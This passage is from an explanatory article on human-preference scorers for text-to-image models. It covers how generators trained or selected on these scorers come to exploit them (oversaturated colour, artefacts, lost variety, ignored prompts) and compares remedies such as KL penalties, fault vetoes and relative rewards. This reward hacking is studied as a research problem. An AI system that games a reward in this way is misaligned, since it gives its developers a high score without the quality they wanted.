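| LAION aesthetic scorer | +0.088 | +0.085 | +0.173 | +0.052 | +0.277 | +2.21 |
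| HPSv3 | +0.043 | +0.249 | +0.265 | +0.039 | +0.205 | +1.23 |
| ImageReward | +0.020 | +0.163 | +0.164 | +0.037 | +0.174 | +0.95 |
| HPS v2 | +0.004 | +0.309 | +0.230 | +0.051 | +0.173 | +0.52 |
| Random choice | −0.003 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.001 | −0.032 | −0.21 |

Training BrushNet on HPS v2 raised its HPSv3, aesthetic and ImageReward scores but barely improved its GPT-4 rating. Training on PickScore lowered the HPS v2 score, yet GPT-4 rated that version highest. Ranking the five versions, each trained on a different scorer, by their PickScore gains gives exactly the same order as ranking them by their GPT-4 gains, while ranking them by their HPS v2 gains gives nearly the reverse order.

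With FLUX.1 Fill, by contrast, GPT-4 rated the version trained on HPS v2 highest among those trained on a single scorer. Training on HPS v2 also raised PickScore more than training on PickScore itself did. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to HPS v2 favouring bright, detailed, vivid images and PickScore favouring plainer ones. By their account, BrushNet's images are already vivid, so training on HPS v2 makes them too vivid, while it improves FLUX.1 Fill's plainer images.

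The follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), traces these preferences to the training data. GPT-4 rated 1,000 pairs from each scorer's dataset for brightness, composition and colour. In HPS v2's data, the winners scored 4.1 points higher than the losers on colour and 3.6 points higher on composition. In Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's training data, the gaps were −0.2 and 0.2. This explains why HPS v2 gives vivid images higher scores, but the Pick-a-Pic gaps are so close to zero that vividness would be expected to have little effect on PickScore's scores, not to lower them.

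Shen and colleagues also tested whether each scorer gave higher scores to a model trained on its own choices. CLIP similarity, VQAScore and Perception Encoder, another model that matches images to text, failed this test with FLUX.1 Fill, sometimes scoring the trained model below the original model or the random control. The researchers therefore called them unreliable evaluators and dropped them from later analyses. The evidence for this is thin, since CLIP similarity fell only from 26.244 to 26.233 on one benchmark and rose with BrushNet. A scorer can also fail because the generator learned little from its choices, even if its scores are sound.

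GPT-4 matched volunteers' choices on 86% of 500 inpainting pairs, though it isn't a neutral judge either. HPS v2 matched 82%, PickScore and the aesthetic scorer 80% each, and ImageReward 77%. At those accuracies, HPS v2 and PickScore must both have matched the volunteers on at least 62% of the pairs. They can agree on most ordinary images and still push a generator in opposite directions when it is optimized for their scores.

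### When a held-out scorer is evidence

A held-out scorer is one that played no part in training or selection. To see what it can detect, write the training scorer's mark for an image as *q* + *c* + *e*, where *q* is the quality people see, *c* is error it shares with the held-out scorer, and *e* is its own error. Training can raise all three. If it leaves the held-out scorer's own errors unchanged on average, the gain on that scorer is

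$$\Delta q + \Delta c$$

If the score from a held-out scorer also rises, the gain in the training score didn't come only from errors unique to the training scorer. But the images may not be much better, because the two scorers can share errors. Suppose the training score rises by 1.0, of which 0.1 comes from better quality, 0.5 from shared errors and 0.4 from errors unique to the training scorer. The held-out score rises by 0.6, which looks like good transfer, though people see hardly any improvement.

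In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training a generator on HPS also raised its aesthetic scores, but the images became worse at combining the requested objects and attributes. The aesthetic scorer couldn't reveal the problem because it doesn't take the prompt as input.

Scorers that take the prompt as input can also fail to detect such a loss. Jang and colleagues built a generator that can steer an image towards higher scores on a chosen set of scorers while making it. When they added the aesthetic scorer to the set, the share of images that beat the original generator's rose from 76.9% to 79.0% on ImageReward and from 72.0% to 77.1% on MPS, neither of which had been used in training. The share fell from 57.2% to 49.1% on CLIP similarity. CLIP is a crude measure of prompt faithfulness, but the two held-out preference scores showed no sign of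 a trade-off.

A gain on a held-out scorer is more convincing when that scorer's known biases oppose those of the training scorer. When FLUX.1 Fill is trained on HPS v2, for example, a gain on PickScore is hard to attribute to vivid colour, because PickScore tends to favour muted images. But opposed biases make a fall harder to interpret. BrushNet's HPS v2 score fell after training on PickScore, perhaps only because the images became less vivid. Averaging scorers can cancel opposite biases but not shared ones, and Yuan and colleagues found that one of their improved averages amplified the shared biases.

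Agreement with people is a better check than agreement between scorers on whether a gain on a held-out scorer is real. Jang and colleagues had people rank images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four retrained versions on 100 prompts. The average human ranking put the four versions in the same order as their win rates on ImageReward, which the researchers' own method hadn't trained on. MPS, also held out, reversed the order of two of them.

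## What happens when images are optimised to raise the score?

Using a scorer to select images or train a generator usually makes the images better at first. If optimisation continues long enough, the score keeps rising while people start to like the images less. How soon this happens depends largely on how far the method can move the generator away from the images it would ordinarily make.

### Four ways to raise a score

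Best-of-N selection applies the least optimisation pressure, because it only picks from images made by an unchanged generator. With N = 100, any given image is at most 100 times more likely to reach the user than if only one image were generated, because it has only 100 chances to appear.

Search over the starting noise also leaves the generator unchanged, but uses the scorer to decide where to look next. One version, sequential Monte Carlo, develops several images at once. At intervals it predicts how each will turn out, scores the predictions, drops the weak candidates and copies the strong ones. The early predictions are blurry, which limits the method. Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward gave uniformly low scores to predictions from the first 15 of 40 denoising steps, and that its scores generally separated good images from bad ones only after step 30. *Explicit Critic Guidance for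 Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared sequential Monte Carlo with plain best-of-N, using the same number of images per prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, best-of-N reached a higher HPS v2.1 score.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights. It treats each denoising step as a decision and the finished image's score as the payoff. In the most common family of methods, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and each image *i* with score $r_i$ gets an advantage

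$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes the steps that led to above-average images more likely. Four images with PickScores of 21.0, 21.2, 21.4 and 22.0 get advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 21.00, 21.02, 21.04 and 21.10 give the same advantages, although PickScore predicts that only 52.5% of people would prefer the highest-scoring of these images to the lowest. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore make tiny, unreliable differences affect training as strongly as large ones.

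The most direct method is to back-propagate through the scorer. Scorers such as ImageReward are differentiable, so software can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score, and from that how to adjust the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues do this with reward feedback learning (ReFL). The generator runs normally to a randomly chosen step among the last ten of 40, then predicts the finished image directly. ImageReward scores this prediction, and the gradient of the score is passed back through that one step to update the weights. When they always used the last step, training was very unstable. They also mixed in ordinary training on captioned images to slow over-fitting.

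Reinforcement learning can use any numerical reward, including an object detector's output, but it learns only from images the generator has made. Back-propagation follows the direction in which the score rises fastest, whether or not a person would see an improvement. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* notes that some researchers have therefore suspected back-propagation of making reward hacking more likely.

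### Light pressure helps

Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to select one of 100 images for each of 100 prompts. People preferred the selected image to a random image from the plain prompt 71.4% of the time. They preferred it 82.0% of the time to a random image from all 20 versions of the prompt, most of which were padded with words of praise. The padding may therefore have made the average image worse, though each figure has a sampling error of seven to nine points.

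PickScore's choice also beat the image with the highest CLIP similarity 71.3% of the time. PickScore's choice had a higher CLIP similarity than the aesthetic scorer's choice for 90.5% of prompts, so selecting purely for looks seems to reduce prompt faithfulness somewhat, even with optimisation this light.

Xu and colleagues found similar gains with ImageReward. They used several scorers to select the top three images from sets of 9, 25 or 64, and three annotators ranked the selections. ImageReward's selections beat random ones 77.1% of the time on average, and beat the aesthetic scorer's 69.8% of the time.

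A simple model shows why a mediocre scorer can help this much. For images of one prompt, let *S* be the score and *Q* the quality a rater sees, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, an image with score *s* has an expected quality of ρ*s*. The expected quality of the top-scoring image is then

$$E[Q_{\text{best}}] = \rho \cdot E[\max(S_1, \ldots, S_N)]$$

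The highest of 100 independent normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.3, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 images therefore raises quality by an average of 0.3 × 2.51, or 0.75 standard deviations. Under this model, the difference in quality between the chosen image and a random one has a standard deviation of about 1.39, so a rater prefers the chosen image with probability Φ(0.75/1.39), or 71%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

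This is very close to the 71.4% that Kirstain and colleagues observed, but the match is partly luck. The 82.0% is the better comparison because both images come from the same pool, and that figure would require a correlation of about 0.5. The 100 candidates also used only five starting noises per prompt, so they varied less than 100 independent images would.

### Why more selection can make images worse

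Under the normal model, selecting from more candidates always improves quality, but with diminishing returns. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.22 standard deviations of quality.

The model assumes that the correlation is the same everywhere. Researchers measure it on ordinary images, which say little about the rare images at the very top of the scale. Imagine that one image in 1,000 has a flaw that the scorer mistakes for excellence. The scorer places it 6 standard deviations above average, while people find it 2 below. Including such images lowers the overall correlation only from 0.30 to 0.28, so a test on ordinary pairs would hardly register them. Best-of-N selection, however, picks one almost every time it appears among the candidates:

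| Number of candidates | Expected top score without the flaw | Expected quality without the flaw | Chance that a flawed image appears | Expected quality with the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1% | 0.44 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 10% | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 63% | −0.91 |

With 100 candidates, selection still improves the average image. With 1,000, the user would be better off with a random one.

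Training can go much further than this. If the scorer overrates a pattern, the generator can learn to produce that pattern for every prompt, even if it was rare at the start. The generator can also combine features that never appeared together in the scorer's training data. The scorer still gives such an image a score, but the score isn't based on human judgements of anything similar.

### The decline

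Under the definition in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a study shows reward hacking only if the score rises and people judge that the images got worse. Many studies report only one of these.

Xu and colleagues found that human preference fell when they compared ReFL with RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a method another team developed at about the same time. In each round of RAFT, the scorer ranks a batch of generated images and the generator trains on the best ones. Both methods started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used ImageReward as the scorer. The table shows how often people preferred the retrained generator's images to the original's, on 466 prompts from real users and 90 prompts designed to be difficult.

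| Training | Real prompts (%) | Difficult prompts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9 | 33.0 |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0 | 26.2 |
| ReFL | 58.8 | 58.5 |

Xu and colleagues attribute RAFT's decline to overfitting that worsens with each round. They add that RAFT's output can be no better than the images it trains on. For a difficult prompt, every candidate may be poor, and the generator then learns from the least bad one.

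The second explanation doesn't require a fault in ImageReward, because a generator trained on its own failures could get worse even with a perfect scorer. The comparison reports only the human results for each round, so it doesn't show whether ImageReward's scores kept rising. RAFT was also the rival method in the paper that introduced ReFL, so a team that specialised in RAFT might have tuned it better. The table does show that a more direct method doesn't necessarily do more damage. ReFL uses the scorer's gradient and still improved the images, probably because the training was short and combined with ordinary training.

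Shekhar and Zhang (2025), in *ROCM*, recorded both halves of the pattern. They trained a consistency model, a generator that needs only a few steps (eight in this case), by back-propagating through the whole generation process. Their objective rewards a high score *R* and penalises distance from the original generator:

$$E[R] - \beta\, D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π_θ is the generator in training, π_ref is the original, *D* measures how far apart their outputs are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Shekhar and Zhang trained models for 10,000 iterations at different values of β, with KL divergence as *D*. Under a strong penalty, human preference stayed close to the scorer's prediction. As they weakened the penalty, both rose, but the prediction rose faster. Human preference peaked at β = 10⁻⁴. With weaker penalties it fell and the images became noisy, while the prediction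 kept rising.

The mathematics of the KL penalty helps to explain this. In the ideal case, the best generator for this objective produces an image *x* with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

If two images were equally likely before training and their scores differ by 0.5, the higher-scoring one becomes 1.6 times as likely as the other with β = 1, 148 times as likely with β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.05. (The useful range of β depends on the units of the score, so these values aren't comparable with ROCM's.) A rare image with a high enough score can become thousands of times as likely as it was before training, whereas best-of-100 selection can't raise any image's chance more than 100-fold. With a weak enough penalty, the generator concentrates on whatever scores highest, including images that were almost impossible before training.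 Shekhar and Zhang similarly explain that the generator moves towards images unlike those the scorer learned from, where a high score no longer indicates quality.

Their comparison with reinforcement learning also tests the suspicion about back-propagation. They used the same kind of consistency model and trained it on HPS v2:

| Training method | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity | ImageReward |
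| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.07 | 0.265 | 0.505 |
| Back-propagation, no penalty | 6.54 | 0.247 | 0.298 |
| Back-propagation with KL penalty | 6.39 | 0.263 | 0.651 |

Without a penalty, back-propagation gave the highest aesthetic score but the lowest scores on ImageReward and CLIP similarity, which both take the prompt into account. With a penalty, it beat reinforcement learning on ImageReward and nearly matched it on CLIP similarity. In a separate test with ten participants and 300 image pairs, people also preferred the penalised version's images overall. The suspicion therefore seems justified only for back-propagation without a penalty.

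A KL penalty may only delay the decline. Liang and colleagues found that the penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar reward hacking once they reached similar rewards. Shekhar and Zhang compared their models after equal numbers of iterations, so the strongly penalised ones may simply have been at an earlier stage of the same decline.

### Four rewards, eight metrics

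*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* gives the most detailed account of how different rewards fail. The researchers trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise, with four rewards: HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

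Each run was to last about 3,000 steps, but the metrics for the HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The researchers followed eight metrics during training, including DeQA, a measure of image quality. The main movements were:

| Training reward | Rose | Fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Object and prompt-match scores |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA |
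| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA |

The combined reward produced smaller but steadier gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. Each of these scores depends on more than one quality, so gains in one may have cancelled losses in another.

A fall in another scorer's output doesn't prove that the images got worse for people. For a broader check, the researchers used WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. They tested versions of Janus-Pro with one billion and seven billion parameters:

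| Model and training | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B, original | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1B, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1B, HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| 7B, original | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7B, HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

When the larger model was trained on HPS, its images became more attractive but, as expected, less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. The smaller model, however, improved on all three qualities when trained on HPS alone, and both models did so with the combined reward. The study calls reward hacking pervasive, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The smaller, weaker model may have had more room for real improvement before it started to exploit the scorer.

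### Why artefacts escape

The researchers also inspected the images and found structural artefacts under all four rewards, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To see why training hadn't removed them, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing artefacts, and checked which image each scorer rated higher. A tie counts as half right in the last column.

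| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53 |
| LAION aesthetic scorer | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42 |

Grounding DINO and ORM failed mainly because they gave both images the same score. An object detector still detects a dog if it has five legs, and the image still matches a prompt that asks for a dog. When their scores for the two images differed, the clean one scored higher about three times out of four.

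HPS always gave the images different scores, but artefacts had almost no bearing on which image scored higher. This may be partly because its image encoder works at low resolution and partly because it was trained on older images with cruder faults. The aesthetic scorer did worse than chance, favouring the flawed images. The sampling error is about ±7 points, so this preference is probably real, at least in this collection, and training on the scorer could encourage artefacts.

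ImageReward was the most accurate of these six, but it was still wrong on nearly a third of pairs. Its annotators had to tick a box for malformed bodies before ranking the images, which may have made them penalise such faults more consistently. This study didn't use ImageReward for training, so the claim that every reward fails to penalise artefacts applies most clearly to the rewards it did use.

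These results explain why artefacts persist better than they explain where artefacts come from. If a warped racket doesn't affect the reward, training doesn't push the generator to straighten it, or to avoid changes that raise the score but distort a shape. ArtifactReward, a judge that the researchers designed as a remedy, measured no meaningful reduction in artefacts during any of the four runs. That doesn't mean training created the artefacts, and the 202 pairs don't establish how many it added.

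### A catalogue of patterns

Apart from artefacts, researchers have reported several recurring changes in generators trained for too long or with too weak a penalty:

| Pattern | Reward | Probable cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversaturated colour | HPS | Raters' preference for vivid images |
| Repeated styles and templates | Human-preference scorers | Concentration on what the scorer likes best |
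| Blank or simplified backgrounds | Object checks | The reward covers only the requested objects |
| Images unrelated to the prompt | Aesthetic score | The scorer doesn't see the prompt |
| Less variety | Aesthetic score | The objective doesn't reward variety |
| Unrequested people, drift towards animation | DiNa-LRM | Unknown |

Oversaturated colour is the effect whose cause has the best evidence. Yuan and colleagues found that HPS v2's training data favours colourful images, and the generator trained on HPS in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* produced vibrant backgrounds and oversaturated colours. Adding Grounding DINO to the reward didn't remove the saturation, which is unsurprising because bright colours are unlikely to lower an object detector's score. Liang and colleagues describe a broader pattern, in which generators trained on human-preference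 scorers repeat the same styles, colours and visual templates. Pick-a-Pic's winning images aren't noticeably more colourful than the losing ones, so colour in the training data can't explain whatever templates PickScore encourages.

Blank backgrounds have a different cause. Liang and colleagues trained generators on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers and colours. The reward is 1 if every check succeeds and 0 otherwise. A street behind the requested bicycle adds nothing to the reward, and it might contain a second bicycle that makes the count wrong. The generators often produced the right objects against almost blank backgrounds. When Liang and colleagues added HPS to the reward, richer scenes returned, which supports the view that backgrounds disappeared because they didn't raise the reward. Reward hacking also started early with such checks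 and was usually more severe than with human-preference scorers.

The same reasoning applies to rewards for legible text. Liang and colleagues' version measures the fraction of the requested characters that a text-recognition program reads correctly, so it doesn't measure the quality of the rest of the picture. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports reward hacking with both a text-recognition reward and PickScore. It also shows examples in which its own method gives better overall image quality than Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for newer generators.

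Aesthetic scorers can lead a generator to ignore the prompt, because a picture that scores well for one prompt scores equally well for any other. Shekhar and Zhang warn that this can produce repetitive images that don't match what the user asked for. *Explore or Converge?* measured the effect when it compared training methods, each stopped at an aesthetic score of about 6. It used LPIPS to measure how different the images look from one another, so a lower value means less variety.

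| Training method | Aesthetic score | LPIPS | CLIP similarity | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original) | 5.51 | 0.646 | 0.243 | 0.916 |
| B2DiffusionRL | 6.03 | 0.647 | 0.241 | 0.965 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.601 | 0.239 | 0.897 |
| DenseReward | 6.01 | 0.548 | 0.244 | 0.723 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.517 | 0.232 | 0.676 |

TDPO and B2DiffusionRL raised the aesthetic score by almost the same amount, but TDPO lost a fifth of the original variety by this measure, while B2DiffusionRL lost none. In the accompanying examples, collapsed generators reused similar backgrounds and placed the subject in the same way.

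Optimising images for even a perfect scorer would be expected to reduce variety somewhat, because the reward is an average of scores for single images. A generator maximises that average by producing only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. Ten copies of an excellent picture get a higher average than ten different pictures that are very good. A user may want several different options, but a scorer that rates images one at a time cannot measure that preference.

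Nobody has clearly explained the last pattern in the table. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiNa-LRM, a scorer built on a diffusion model that works on the generator's compressed representation of an image instead of its pixels. In a short ReFL run of 150 steps, scores from the held-out scorer PickScore rose along with DiNa-LRM's, with no obvious sign of hacking. In a much longer reinforcement-learning run, people appeared in images whose prompts hadn't asked for them, and the style drifted towards animation by step 780. Liu and colleagues suggest that a scorer working on compressed images may miss some faults in the pixels, but that doesn't easily explain something as large as an extra person. DiNa-LRM may have learned from its training pairs that people tend to prefer images with figures in them. Testing this would require comparing otherwise similar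 images with and without people.

Which pattern appears depends on the training setup as well as the scorer. When Shekhar and Zhang trained on the aesthetic score with different distance penalties, each penalty produced a distinct style, and all of the styles scored highly. Without any penalty, the images were incoherent and noisy. A pattern seen in one training run is therefore a sign of what can score highly, but not necessarily of what scores highest.

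## Which measures make a scorer harder to exploit?

No known remedy stops the decline altogether. Some delay it, and others remove a particular exploit, usually one that somebody has already noticed. Only some of the evidence for these remedies comes from people, and the rest comes from other scorers or multimodal judges, which can share the training scorer's errors.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence from people | Effect on exploits |
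| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty | How far the generator can move | Ten participants in one study | Delays them |
| Second reward | The training signal | Only as part of a larger recipe | Delays them, and can remove one that it penalises |
| Fault detectors with a veto | The training signal | Public votes on the same recipe | Target faults on a list |
| ArtifactReward | The training signal | None | Reduces artefacts |
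| Relative reward | The training signal | Ratings on 500 prompts | Cancels biases that don't depend on the prompt |
| Flattened scorer | The gradient | 17 raters, too few to settle it | Should remove narrow ones |
| Newer training data | The scorer | 12 raters on 100 prompts | No clear delay |

### Keeping the generator close to the original

A KL penalty lowers the reward as the generator moves away from the original model. The exact divergence is impractical to compute for a diffusion model, so in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead give both models the same noisy image and penalise the squared difference between their predictions.

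The tables in the paper introducing Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) compare versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rewarded for either passing GenEval's object checks or rendering legible text. For each reward, Flow-GRPO produced two versions, one with a penalty and one without, and CRD produced a third. The last five columns show results from scorers not used in training.

| Reward and method | Reward reached | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | CLIP similarity | HPS v2.1 |
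| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.63 objects, 0.59 text | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 27.99 | 0.279 |
| Objects, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 | – | – |
| Objects, penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 29.25 | 0.274 |
| Objects, CRD | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 | 28.44 | 0.284 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 | – | – |
| Text, penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 28.86 | 0.282 |
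| Text, CRD | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 | 28.48 | 0.281 |

The penalty barely reduced the reward, and all three scorers with values for both kinds of run rated the penalised version higher. For the object checks, the PickScore gap of 1.21 corresponds to a predicted preference of about 77% for the penalised version's images. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this prediction with people, and the runs without a penalty have no CLIP or HPS v2.1 scores.

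These results seem to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that runs with and without a penalty show similar hacking once they reach similar rewards. The type of reward may explain part of the difference. An object check has a maximum score of 1, and many different images reach it, so a penalty can steer the generator towards those most like its original output. A preference scorer has no such maximum, and images may get its highest scores only if they differ greatly from the original output.

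CRD starts from the formula for the ideal generator under a KL penalty. According to that formula, an image's reward equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the image has become, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute the constant, but it is the same for every image of a prompt, so subtracting the group average removes it:

$$r_i - \bar{r} = \beta\,(\ell_i - \bar{\ell}), \qquad \ell_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_i)}$$

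CRD trains the generator to satisfy this equation, using a slowly updated copy of the generator as the reference. A separate penalty, proportional to the image's reward, keeps the generator close to the original model. An image with a reward of 0.2 gets a fifth of the full penalty, so the generator can change low-scoring images more freely than high-scoring ones. Two rival methods reached 0.97 on text, against CRD's 0.92, but their ImageReward scores fell to −0.81 and −0.64. CRD's ImageReward score may be better partly because CRD stopped at a lower text score.

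The right strength varies between generators. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion XL made good images at a strength of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at such values and did best at 0.1. Testing each value took a separate run of 32 GPU-hours.

A penalty can also prevent real improvement. In *iADD* (2026), a generator trained with a penalty was more robust to hacking but performed worse than one trained without it. *GARDO* (2025) argues that any fixed reference model eventually constrains the generator, so it updates the reference during training. Zhu and colleagues warn that if the reference follows the generator too closely, both can drift away from the original model. In their test with a fast-moving reference, the images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds.

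The clearest evidence for a penalty comes from training with the LAION aesthetic scorer, which ignores the prompt. *PRDP* (2024) used it to train generators on the names of 45 animals. A method without a penalty came to produce similar images for every prompt, while PRDP, which includes one, still produced images that matched their prompts. The two methods differ in other ways, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

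### Combining rewards

A second reward helps when it penalises something the first one overlooks. For example, adding HPS to object checks restored missing backgrounds. Liang and colleagues found that combining rewards delayed reward hacking and made it milder, but with long enough training the model could still come to rely on shortcuts, so they recommend stopping early.

Part of that delay may come from slower progress on each reward. After 300 iterations of training on CLIP similarity, HPS v2.1 and GenEval together, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.313 on HPS v2.1 and 0.924 on GenEval. Versions trained on HPS v2.1 alone and GenEval alone reached 0.364 and 0.976, respectively.

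Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that mixing scorers with opposite biases only produces a compromise. CLIP similarity tends to reward underexposed images, and HPS v2.1 tends to reward oversaturated ones. Mixing them can balance brightness and colour, but it doesn't make either scorer better at recognising a good image.

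How a developer combines the rewards also matters. Ban and colleagues found that a plain weighted average worked poorly. They instead rescale each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the current batch, so that a reward with a wide range doesn't dominate. They also turn off rewards that don't suit the prompt. For example, they penalize unrequested objects only if a language model has classed the prompt as strict, because someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be happy to get some flowers too. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand, and their labels matched the model's on 89.5% of them.

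### Detecting known faults

Ban and colleagues also looked for ways their generators exploited the preference scorer, and found unrequested garbled text and photorealistic images in response to prompts for cartoons. A multimodal judge checks for these faults during training. It can detect garbled text from a single image. To detect a drift towards photorealism, it compares the new image with one from the original generator, with the pair shown in both orders.

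If the judge finds a fault, it vetoes any positive preference reward. With *z* as the rescaled preference reward and *v* equal to 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise, the new reward is

$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

An image with garbled text and a preference reward of 1.6 therefore gets 0, while a garbled image with −0.4 keeps its −0.4. Avoiding the fault adds no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by passing the detector's check. However, 0 is an average preference reward, so a vetoed image can still score higher than a clean image with −0.5. The detectors also can't catch faults that aren't on the list.

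Blind public votes give fairly strong evidence that the recipe as a whole works. FLUX.2-dev gained 69 rating points, far more than the uncertainty of about 14 points on each rating. Ideogram-4, a stronger generator, rose only from 1204 to 1224, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes against its original version. The votes don't show how much the vetoes contributed, because the recipe also includes checklists and averages the weights of several separately trained versions. The preference scorer learned from votes on the same site, so the gains might be smaller with other judges.

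ArtifactReward, from *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, targets distorted shapes. The reward is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure rewrote the question repeatedly, using about 200 labelled images, until the answers separated clean images from flawed ones. The model itself was not retrained. The final version of the question tells the model to look for flaws such as blending errors and odd lighting, and to ignore deliberate surrealism.

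ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs and tied on two, for an accuracy of 80%, compared with ImageReward's 68%. If the images used to tune the question overlap with the test pairs, the 80% is too high.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS when training the larger Janus-Pro raised GPT-4o's realism rating from 0.475 to 0.661, above the original model's 0.547. The aesthetic rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. Removing artefacts didn't fully restore consistency with the prompt, which rose only from 0.416 to 0.426, compared with 0.434 for the original model. No people rated these images. A generator trained for longer might also learn to produce artefacts that Qwen2.5-VL overlooks.

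### Scoring an image under two prompts

Shen and colleagues try to cancel a scorer's biases with a method called semantic relative preference optimisation (SRPO). They score the same image twice, once with a desired phrase such as "Realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one such as "CG Render", and use the difference as the reward. For a scorer built like CLIP, with image embedding *f* and text embeddings $C_1$ and $C_2$, the reward is

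$$r = f \cdot C_1 - f \cdot C_2 = f \cdot (C_1 - C_2)$$

If vivid colour adds 0.02 to an image's score whatever the prompt says, the scores for both phrases include that 0.02, and subtracting one from the other removes it. The difference shows how much better the image fits one phrase than the other.

The main test used FLUX.1-dev, with HPS v2.1 as the scorer for every method. Five trained annotators rated the images for each of 500 prompts. The table shows how often they gave the top rating, "excellent".

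| Training | HPS v2.1 score | Realism (%) | Aesthetics (%) | Overall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original) | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

ReFL, DanceGRPO (a version of GRPO) and Direct-Align all raised the HPS score, yet annotators rated fewer of their images excellent. SRPO left the HPS score unchanged, but the share of its images rated excellent rose more than fivefold, to 29.4%. Even if each prompt counted as a single rating, the sampling error on that share would be only about ±4 percentage points.

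Most of SRPO's gain must depend on the relative reward, because Direct-Align, the same training procedure with the ordinary HPS reward, did no better than the original. Direct-Align adds known noise to a finished image, has the generator remove a small part of it, and subtracts the rest exactly. This allows training on early denoising steps, where ReFL's one-step predictions are inaccurate.

Much of that gain is in realism, which SRPO's phrases targeted. The method works less well for styles that were rare in the scorer's training data. "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like artefacts, and annotators mostly rated those images about the same as the original model's. Subtraction also can't remove a bias tied to the phrases. If the scorer associates "realistic" with a certain kind of lighting, SRPO will push every image towards that lighting.

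### Flattening the scorer

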